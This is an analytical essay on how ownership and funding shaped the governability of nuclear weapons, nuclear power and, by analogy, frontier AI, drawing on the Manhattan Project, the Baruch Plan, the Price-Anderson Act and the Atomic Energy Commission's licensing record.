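# How ownership and funding affect the control of powerful technologies: nuclear energy, genetic engineering and AI

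## What ownership, funding and governability mean

States, universities and companies have each built technologies so powerful that outsiders wanted a say in how far the work should go. The United States government built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the early 1970s academic biologists, many of them on public grants, learned to join DNA from different organisms. Companies that answer to investors now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In each case people have tried to pause the technology, license it or limit it by international agreement, with mixed results. Governability means how feasible it is to impose and enforce such controls.

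Governments have raced each other to build weapons, and companies have operated under strict licensing for decades. Governability may therefore not depend on who owns the developer (the organisation that builds the technology) or who pays for it, or it may vary with them for reasons that have little to do with ownership. It still seems natural to expect a connection, because a government can tell its own laboratory to stop, while a company's shareholders lose money when the company stops.

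### States, universities and companies

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) describes states, firms and researchers by their goals, resources and constraints. A state wants economic growth and military strength from a strategic technology, but also protection from its dangers, and these aims can conflict. A state that profits from an activity it must also restrain has an owner-regulator conflict. Companies want profit, while academic researchers want some mix of prestige, knowledge and, where they can sell their results, money.

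Ownership structure means who holds the legal right to control a developer or its assets, and who receives the gains. The standard argument about control comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). No contract can list everything that might happen, so the owner decides what to do about events it leaves out, such as a newly discovered danger. Economists call this power residual control rights. In the paper's main example, a contractor who controls a prison can hire cheaper guards without the government's consent, which the manager of a public prison would need.

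Funding is separate from ownership. A university owns its laboratory and employs the staff, but the laboratory may depend on a government agency for grants. The agency cannot close the laboratory, but it can attach a funding condition, a rule that binds only those who accept the funder's money. The laboratory can avoid the rule by finding other money. Leung notes that private money tends to limit how much basic research scientists can do and whether they can publish openly.

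Many developers fit none of the three categories. A government can own a facility and sell a company the right to run it for some years. Hart and colleagues observe that the company then holds the residual control for that period. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the mixture of government and private roles in the Internet changed over time. The US Defense Department paid for the Internet's early development, the National Science Foundation managed a backbone network through the 1980s, and in 1995 the government stopped funding that network and privatised its infrastructure. Public benefit corporations also mix categories, because they are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company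 or its assets to state ownership, can suddenly move a developer from one category to another.

### Pausing, licensing and agreeing

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, whereas a ban is presumed to be permanent. A moratorium may be voluntary, set by a funder or required by law. Before a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, molecular biologists suspended some of their own gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks better.

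Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. Nobody in the United States may operate a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. How well licensing works depends largely on the authority. A regulator may serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture.

International agreements bind states, which must then regulate whoever develops or uses the technology within their borders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the example of nuclear technology, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets out states' commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they keep them. Such checking, called verification, is harder for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, because a permitted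 activity can hide a forbidden one. Regulation can also be slow to develop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which treats national rules and international agreements as separate steps, notes that national regulation of nuclear power grew piece by piece over some seventy years.

### Five ways ownership could matter

Who can order work on a technology to stop depends partly on who owns it. In a state laboratory, the order can come down the chain of command. In a company, it has to come from the board, whoever controls the board, or a government with legal power over private firms. A grant-giver can end its funding but cannot order the work to stop.

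Developers also lose different things by stopping. A company loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market, which hurts its investors. An academic group loses time and the credit for being first. A state may have to go without a weapon that it believes a rival will get, so I would not assume, as people often do, that profit is the strongest motive to continue.

How much outsiders can see of a technology depends partly on who owns it. Academics usually publish their work, while states classify theirs and companies keep trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, found that verification has to accommodate both kinds of secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows that a large cluster of AI chips is easy enough to find because it needs power and cooling. But the cluster may run both commercial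 products and military programmes, so an inspector could learn a company's secrets and a state's at once. State ownership alone hardly removes the conflict between secrecy and inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

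Governability also depends on how many developers must agree. Vermeer credits the success of the 1970s moratorium partly to the small size of the research community and its shared view of the risks. Later proposals for a moratorium on editing human embryos involved more people and more commercial money, and leading scientists disagreed about whether to have one. A state monopoly reduces the number of developers within a country to one, but it doesn't reduce the number of states that must agree.

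Political influence is the last of the five. Companies lobby, advertise and help write technical standards, so Leung treats them as political actors with economic motives. Public bodies also have influence, through ministers, legislators and voters who depend on them.

### When a developer goes ahead: an illustration

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a developer gains *b* by going ahead with a project, the project has probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm. If it looks only to its own interest, it proceeds when

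*b* > *s* × *p* × *H*

If *H* is 1000 and *p* is 0.05, the expected harm is 50. A firm that would gain 10 and bear a tenth of the expected harm, which is 5, proceeds. A body that would gain the same amount but bear all 50 stops. Public ownership does not guarantee restraint, however, because a state that fears a rival may value its gain at 60 and proceed even though it bears all of the harm. Formal models of AI racing build on similar logic.

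One ordinary legal reason *s* can fall below one is that a person who causes harm can lose only what he owns. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but his expected liability is only a tenth of that, $1,000. Limited liability for companies and legal caps on damages have the same effect (Dari Mattiacci 2003).

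The state bears some of the remainder. Trout (2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help from disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail. Even so, *s* = 1 is too high for most states, because harm that crosses a border falls partly on foreigners and the officials who decide rarely bear the harm themselves.

Compulsory insurance can also raise *s* without a change of owner. If the law makes Shavell's imaginary person buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so he faces half of the expected harm before he starts. In the invented example, the firm stops as soon as its share of the expected harm passes one fifth (10 divided by 50), so an insurance rule could stop it even if its owners stayed the same. But such a rule can shut out people whose activity would do more good than harm, and if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, being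 insured makes customers less careful.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a similar view of companies, using a fuller model meant for technologies such as generative AI. In this model, firms "internalize only part of the social damages" and may therefore adopt the technology too fast. The model also gives a reason for delay that the inequality above leaves out. Some uses cannot be reversed, and each period that passes without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so society does best to adopt gradually and learn as it goes.

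The best evidence on how public and private owners behave concerns routine pollution and reactor safety, which are far removed from new weapons or frontier AI. It does not consistently favour either kind of owner. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, compared public facilities in the United States with similar private ones. On average, a public power plant or hospital was 9% more likely than a private one to be in breach of the Clean Air Act, and regulators were 20% less likely to fine it for a breach. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones. These differences arise because a public agency needs political support to raise money for compliance, a fine on it falls on the public that the regulator serves, and nobody can close a town's only water supplier. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) add, in the journal article behind these figures, that a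 regulator suffers politically for penalising another government.

Profit can favour caution. Around 2000, about half of US commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the rest, and found that safety at the sold reactors improved after the sales. A safety incident can shut a plant, and Hausman expects managers in a competitive market to avoid such costly shutdowns. The finding is open to dispute, as a replication study by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several objections, which Hausman's *Comment* (2019) addresses. It also concerns a change from one form of regulated business to another under the same licensing system.

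### Rival explanations

The inequality depends on the developer's estimate of *p* as well as on ownership. If a developer believes that *p* is 0.005 rather than 0.05, the expected harm drops to 5, and it will go ahead for a gain of 10 even if it would bear all of the harm. Consensus on the danger may then matter more than who owns the laboratory.

Three more rival explanations for governability recur in the history: the cost of entry, controllable materials and visibility. When entry is expensive, there are few developers to regulate. Regulators can count and lock up a material such as uranium, but they can't do this with software. Visibility, meaning how easily outsiders can detect the activity, may depend more on the technology than on the owner's secrecy.

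Vermeer compares four technologies on traits of this kind:

| Trait | Nuclear | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for new developers to enter | Yes | No | No | Less so over time |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "no" on dual use for genetic engineering describes biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer warns that the threats and the technology have since changed. The advice for AI depends on its traits. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, governance may have to rely on shared norms, as it did for genetic engineering.

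The table has no row for ownership or consensus, though the text discusses both and gives consensus a great deal of weight. Leaving out ownership matters because it also differed across the four columns. Nuclear technology and encryption both began in government hands, but only nuclear technology stayed under fairly firm control. The last two rows could explain this, since encryption was cheap to develop and had nothing physical to guard. But encryption had also spread to academics and software companies by the time the US government tried to restrict it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and adding a row for ownership would not have helped much.

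### What a handful of cases can show

Part of the trouble is that four rival explanations, each either present or absent, and three kinds of developer make 48 possible combinations, but there are only a handful of historical cases. Leung looked for past technologies that resembled AI in economic value, military relevance and breadth of use, found seven candidates and kept three. Nuclear technology was not among the three, because its uses are too narrow. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so neither set is a random sample.

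Writers on AI nonetheless keep comparing it to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy. Among the differences they consistently raise are that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on, that AI software is intangible, and that there is no agreement about AI's risks. Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on a close likeness. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from past failures, and makes it easier to discuss bold proposals, since governments once seriously considered the international ownership plan of 1946. I find this persuasive, but a claim about the effect of ownership also depends on what would have happened under a different owner. Hatz cites historians' standard concerns about such judgments, which are that history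 has no direct counterfactuals, the sample is often a single case, and the surviving record may be biased.

A single case can still refute a universal claim, such as that nobody can license a profitable industry. Letters, minutes and statutes can show who had the power to order a stop and what reasons they gave for using it or not. This is evidence that a mechanism operated, even where the size of its effect is unknown. The most informative comparisons hold the technology fixed while the owner changes, as Hausman's did with dozens of reactors and a control group that was never sold. Nuclear energy and genetic engineering each acquired commercial developers after a period in public or academic hands, so a before-and-after comparison is possible for both, but neither has a control group that stayed in those hands.

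## Nuclear weapons under state monopoly, 1939–1953

University physicists studied nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, before any state took it over. News of the discovery reached New York from Europe in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist who had no job, saw that it might lead to a bomb. If a uranium nucleus released neutrons when it split, those neutrons could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. He now wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing what they found.

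### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard had no authority over anyone, so he needed every laboratory to agree to withhold its results. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. By mid-March the Columbia group had found that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to delay printing.

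Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris then published the news that fission releases neutrons. Szilard thought the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission produced, was still worth hiding. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but went along.

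The French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away and that industrial nuclear power would come first. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February that he supposed every nuclear laboratory was working on fission, and had not mentioned secrecy. If others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union.

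No investor had a stake in this, but the French reasoned much as a company might about its competitors. They expected to lose if they alone held back, and they didn't trust the others to hold back too.

Self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later, after war had broken out. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which American journals referred papers on fission, so individual authors no longer decided whether to publish. Physicists withheld two findings from that spring: that carbon would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and that reactors could make plutonium, a new bomb material. German physicists, misled by their own measurement, gave up on graphite, a form of carbon. Academics' restraint may therefore have done some good before the state owned anything. But according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*,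 in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

### A state project run by contractors

In June 1942 the scattered research groups came under the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran. Secrecy was no longer voluntary. Investigators checked researchers' backgrounds, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, limited what each person could know. Scientists who disliked the Army's terms had nowhere else to do the work. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell, who wrote in 1946 that free research in the field had stopped abruptly in 1941 and that work had continued in secret with "unlimited support".

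The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion. The government owned the main plants and laboratories, but private companies and universities built and ran them under contract. DuPont, a chemical company, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Some contractors were paid more than DuPont, but none owned the plutonium or could sell a bomb. If the government had cancelled the work, the companies' shareholders would have lost only a contract. Using private firms in this case did not give private investors control over the technology.

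Congress had little control either. The War Department told only a few congressional leaders what the money was for. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Groves's power grew. He was first responsible for building plants, and later also for research, weapon design, security and intelligence. He could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence, and he used the same advantage to avoid questions from Congress.

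An order to stop is of little use unless the leaders who give it know what their subordinates are doing. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946 and Truman signed it in August. The Act transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A joint committee of both houses of Congress would oversee the Commission.

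The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium) and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could not own reactor fuel or reactors that produced plutonium in quantity, and they could not patent inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material. They could still mine uranium, though they needed a licence to sell the ore, and run the Commission's plants as contractors. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House of Representatives, calls the law an unprecedented intrusion by the federal government into private enterprise. The law in effect ruled out private nuclear power until Congress allowed it in 1954.

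The Act also treated whole categories of nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Officials could not share industrial know-how with any foreign country until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb and whose leaders believed that Roosevelt had promised full postwar collaboration. Britain had by then restarted its own project, and tested a bomb in October 1952.

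Within the United States, nuclear weapons were about as easy to govern as a technology can be, because there were no private developers to license or pause. Congress had also prepared for international control by providing that a future treaty would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. But Wu suggests that the secrecy rules may have made other countries doubt that the Americans meant to give up their monopoly.

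### The case for international ownership

The United Nations set up its own Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, did most of the drafting. The other consultants included a vice president of General Electric and the president of a telephone company. In March they produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed that neither governments nor companies should control uranium mines or plutonium reactors.

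The consultants started from the fact that most steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb. If a treaty allows a country to run a reactor for electricity but forbids it to put the plutonium into weapons, finding a reactor is not evidence of a violation. An inspector has to show that plutonium is going missing or that the owner intends to misuse it. They concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security under such a treaty. Rival nations would each fear that another was cheating, and the ban itself would tempt them to cheat first. This would be true whether a nation or its citizens ran the reactor, because the rivalry would be the same.

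The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities: the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plutonium reactors and the plants that separate uranium for bombs. Any mine the Authority did not own would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. They would look for what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls "an operation that should not be going on at all", which is much easier than catching the misuse of a lawful one. One hidden mine might escape notice, but the consultants thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

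The last step in the argument for ownership was that the Authority needed expertise. Atomic technology was changing fast. If the Authority only policed other people's work, it would soon know too little to recognise a new danger or a new way to cheat, and good scientists would not want to work there. The Authority therefore had to build reactors, prospect for ore and even do research on atomic explosives. This reason for ownership was unrelated to profit or loyalty, and depended on an owner learning things about a technology that an outside regulator does not.

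Nations and companies would keep the less dangerous work under licence. They could build small research reactors, for example, and later power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would spread its own plants among nations. Any country could seize the plants on its territory, and a token United Nations guard could not stop this. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and its rivals would have similar plants on their own soil.

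Some of the technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" the leased fuel by mixing in another isotope so that it could run a power station but not explode. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and nobody has made it work. Prospectors later found uranium in places nobody had expected in 1946, so the Authority would have had far more ground to watch. Groves and James Conant, another member of Acheson's committee, complained at the time that the consultants had played down the need for inspection. The Authority's geologists would in any case have needed access to every country, including the Soviet Union.

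Even so, the argument bears on two of the rival explanations for why a technology can be governed, which are that it is visible and that its materials can be controlled. The consultants used an ownership rule to make cheating more visible. The rule could work only because a bomb needed a rare ore and enormous factories, so ownership alone would not have been enough.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan before he presented it in June 1946.

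One of Baruch's changes was to leave mining in national or private hands, under licence and inspection, so that the Authority would own uranium only once it was out of the ground. He made this change because mining executives had argued to him against international ownership, and the mining engineer on his own delegation doubted that one agency could manage all the world's ore. Another delegate pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of other mining and would not hand over those mines. The change weakened the first step of the original argument, because a national or private mine was once again lawful and might be misused. Acheson had warned Baruch's team that the Soviet Union would not accept a system that relied mainly on inspection. Private owners thus influenced an arms control proposal even though the state held the monopoly on bombs.

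Baruch also proposed that a state that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Acheson and others thought the quarrel over the veto pointless, since a great power that broke such a treaty would face the threat of war whatever the Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would give up their bombs last. The United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn from the plan.

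Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order, with all states banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months before supervision began. Each state would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The Americans would not consider this because it required them to disarm before anyone could check the Soviet Union.

The Soviet government objected to international ownership itself. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the Authority would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. In 1948 Andrei Vyshinsky told the United Nations General Assembly that the Authority could paralyse a country's economic development, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of Soviet military targets. The fear that the United States and its allies would control the Authority had some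 basis, because they had a majority in the United Nations.

India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the plan in substance but asked why uranium and thorium should be internationally owned while oil stayed in private hands with no international control. India thought that full inspection and control of production would be enough. American mining executives, a communist government and a newly independent state had now all rejected international ownership of ore.

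At the end of December 1946, the United Nations commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The report did not insist on international ownership of mines. A second report, in September 1947, moved back towards the Acheson-Lilienthal position and denied nations and individuals any property rights in nuclear materials or dangerous plants. The Soviet Union voted against it. Moscow accepted neither report, so Baruch's concession to the mining companies probably did not decide the outcome. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August.

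### Whether state monopoly made agreement easier

In 1946 the conditions for an international agreement on nuclear weapons looked unusually good. Very few governments could hope to build a bomb soon, and each could make its own citizens comply with an agreement. The American government had put nearly the whole industry into public ownership, and Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself. No company had a large investment in reactors to protect. Influential people in Washington seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on the bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe regard as a rare moment in history.

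Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. The Americans had sent millions of soldiers home and relied on the bomb to protect Western Europe. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and does not seem to have feared an arms race. In their view, better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. Success would have required a radically different situation, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia or two powers of equal strength. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

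Having only a few states involved was not enough to produce agreement, because each stood to lose far more by stopping than a company does. The cost did not deter the Soviet Union either. Stalin's government paid for a bomb even though Soviet economic output in 1946 was only about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

State control of information may have made officials less willing to give up the American nuclear monopoly, because those who expected it to last saw less reason to do so. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which by his figures controlled 97% of output in December 1945. He didn't explain this because the effort was secret, so few people could challenge his forecast. Conant and Vannevar Bush, two of the government's senior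 scientific advisers, had predicted three or four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case widely.

It is harder to say how much of this secrecy came from state ownership. Any government at war would probably have classified the bomb, even if a company had invented it. The rivalry with the Soviet Union also had causes unrelated to who owned the reactors.

The clearest test of whether a state would restrain itself came after the talks had failed. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. The project had no shareholders to object to a halt, and President Truman could have ordered one on his own authority. In January 1950 he told the Commission to continue, largely because the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb first. The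 United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

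## Nuclear power companies, licences and treaties, 1953–1978

By 1953 some American officials believed a second nuclear race had begun, this one to build power stations. Britain was making progress with reactors for electricity, and Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race. Forecasts of electricity demand gave no urgent reason to build nuclear plants, and the government wanted private reactors more than most companies wanted to build them. Walker and Wellock explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that Congress ended the state monopoly mainly to protect American prestige and technological leadership.

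### Licences for private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence and gave them access to technical data that had been secret. A company first needed a construction permit, which it could get without a finished design if the Commission found "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. When the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the Commission issued a second approval, a licence to load fuel and operate. The Commission's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each reviewed the application before the commissioners decided.

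This arrangement let construction start while engineers were still working on safety problems. The owner had already paid for the plant by the time the Commission made its final decision, which made a refusal very expensive.

Few companies rushed to apply, because a nuclear station would cost much more than a coal plant and nobody expected quick profits. The Commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories and to lend them government fuel free for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans. Many Democrats in Congress thought this too slow, and in 1956 two of them introduced a bill requiring the government to build six pilot plants itself. The bill lost narrowly. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, wanted private industry to build the plants, so he needed to show that companies were doing so.

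### The liability cap

Subsidies did not solve the problem of insuring against accidents. Insurance companies formed pools to offer $60 million of cover per reactor, at least four times what any other American industry could buy, but a bad accident might cost far more. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said it would build its reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden station, already under construction in Illinois, unless Congress acted.

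Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million on top of the $60 million of private insurance, and the Act capped the combined liability of the operator, builder and suppliers at the total of $560 million. If the damage was greater, Congress promised to review the case and take whatever action it thought necessary. *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that the law still does not specify where money above the cap would come from.

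The staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy had suggested the $500 million as the halfway point between zero and a billion, not as an estimate of anything. The Commission's staff had proposed unlimited government cover, which would have assured victims of full compensation, but Senator Clinton Anderson did not want to give the industry a "blank check".

According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, a 1957 Commission report known as WASH-740 estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The table applies the Act to an accident of that size. Its second column uses the rules in force by 1978, after Congress required all reactor owners to contribute if any one of them had an accident.

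| Who would pay for $7 billion of damage ($ millions) | 1957 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | 60 | 140 |
| Contributions from all reactor owners | 0 | 315 |
| Federal government | 500 | 105 |
| Nobody, unless Congress voted more money | 6,440 | 6,440 |

In 1957, the operator's insurance would have covered less than 1% of the damage and taxpayers about 7%. Victims had no assurance of recovering the other 92%. By 1978 the cap had not changed, but the industry was paying for most of the fund, and each owner had a financial reason to care about the safety of other companies' reactors.

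Even without the cap, companies would not have borne all of the possible harm, because a utility that owed $7 billion would have gone bankrupt long before it paid. The cap probably mattered more to small suppliers and to a manufacturer such as General Electric, which had large businesses outside nuclear power to lose. In 1975, when Congress was considering whether to renew the Act, the pump maker Ingersoll-Rand said it would leave the nuclear business unless its liability was limited.

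Economists disagree about what the liability cap was worth. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated from insurance premiums that it was worth $60 million a year per reactor before 1982. A reply with the same title (1998) argues that they misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6–15 million.

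The companies' threats not to build without a subsidy are believable, because they expected little profit from nuclear power in the 1950s and would have lost little by leaving. But companies that wanted a subsidy had an obvious reason to make such threats, and in January 1956 an advisory panel had told Congress that the lack of insurance would not hold up private projects for at least two or three years. Two courts later accepted the threats as real. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the federal judge James McMillan found that managers had refused to proceed without assurance that "someone besides their stockholders would run the major risks". He struck down the cap on liability, partly because he thought it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978. Chief Justice Burger replied that the cap did not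 weaken the licensing reviews and that a utility would itself suffer heavy losses in an accident.

Congress could therefore have held back private nuclear power in 1957 by doing nothing, but this might not have held back nuclear power as a whole. Defenders of the Act told the Supreme Court that without it the government would have built the reactors itself, and the narrow defeat of the 1956 bill makes this plausible.

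Ownership of the fuel was the last part of the state monopoly to end. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law that allowed companies to own enriched uranium and plutonium. According to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, the law deleted an earlier finding that government title to these materials was essential to national security, but left the Commission's regulatory powers unaffected. Congress had separated control from ownership, so a company could own its fuel but still needed permission to possess and use it.

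### A promoter that issued the licences

Because liability was capped, the public depended heavily on the Commission to keep reactors safe. But the 1954 Act also required the Commission to promote nuclear power, and the Commission continued to make weapons. Its record is the main historical test of the conflict between owning a technology and regulating it.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". During the review, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the Commission voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold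 Vance, who voted for it, said the Commission would not ordinarily do this, but that waiting might delay a very important programme. The Commission also refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

Congress responded by attaching reforms to the Price-Anderson Act. The reforms made the advisory committee's reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing for every reactor application. The Commission disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the liability cap. Committee staff had considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted it could recruit enough qualified people.

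As utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers, the Commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation, and experts no longer trusted the containment building to hold if the core melted, so safety now depended on the emergency cooling system. Yet the Commission moved money from research on such accidents to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a national priority.

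In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core because it ran out through the break that had drained the original coolant. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress, because it was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. It then issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. Scientists in its laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about those rules.

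Critics complained about the Commission's environmental record as well as accidents. The Commission said it had no legal power to regulate the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes. Courts agreed, but the Commission opposed bills to give it that power unless coal plants faced the same rules, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. One critic compared its two roles, promoting and regulating nuclear power, to letting a fox guard the henhouse. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had made "a mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews.

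Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new research agency took over its work on developing energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. Distrust of having one agency do both jobs was only part of the reason for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster, and the industry also wanted quicker decisions.

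In the 1950s the old Commission was keener on reactors than the utilities were, largely for reasons of state such as prestige and rivalry with the Soviet Union, so it would be too simple to call it a captured regulator. By the late 1960s the industry was pressing for faster licensing too. In an official history published by the successor agency, Walker and Wellock credit the regulatory staff with working conscientiously and imposing requirements that the industry opposed. Even so, the breeder permit and the secrecy over the cooling tests are good evidence that the Commission's promotional role distorted safety decisions. Selling the reactors to private owners did not remove the conflict, because the state still wanted the industry to grow.

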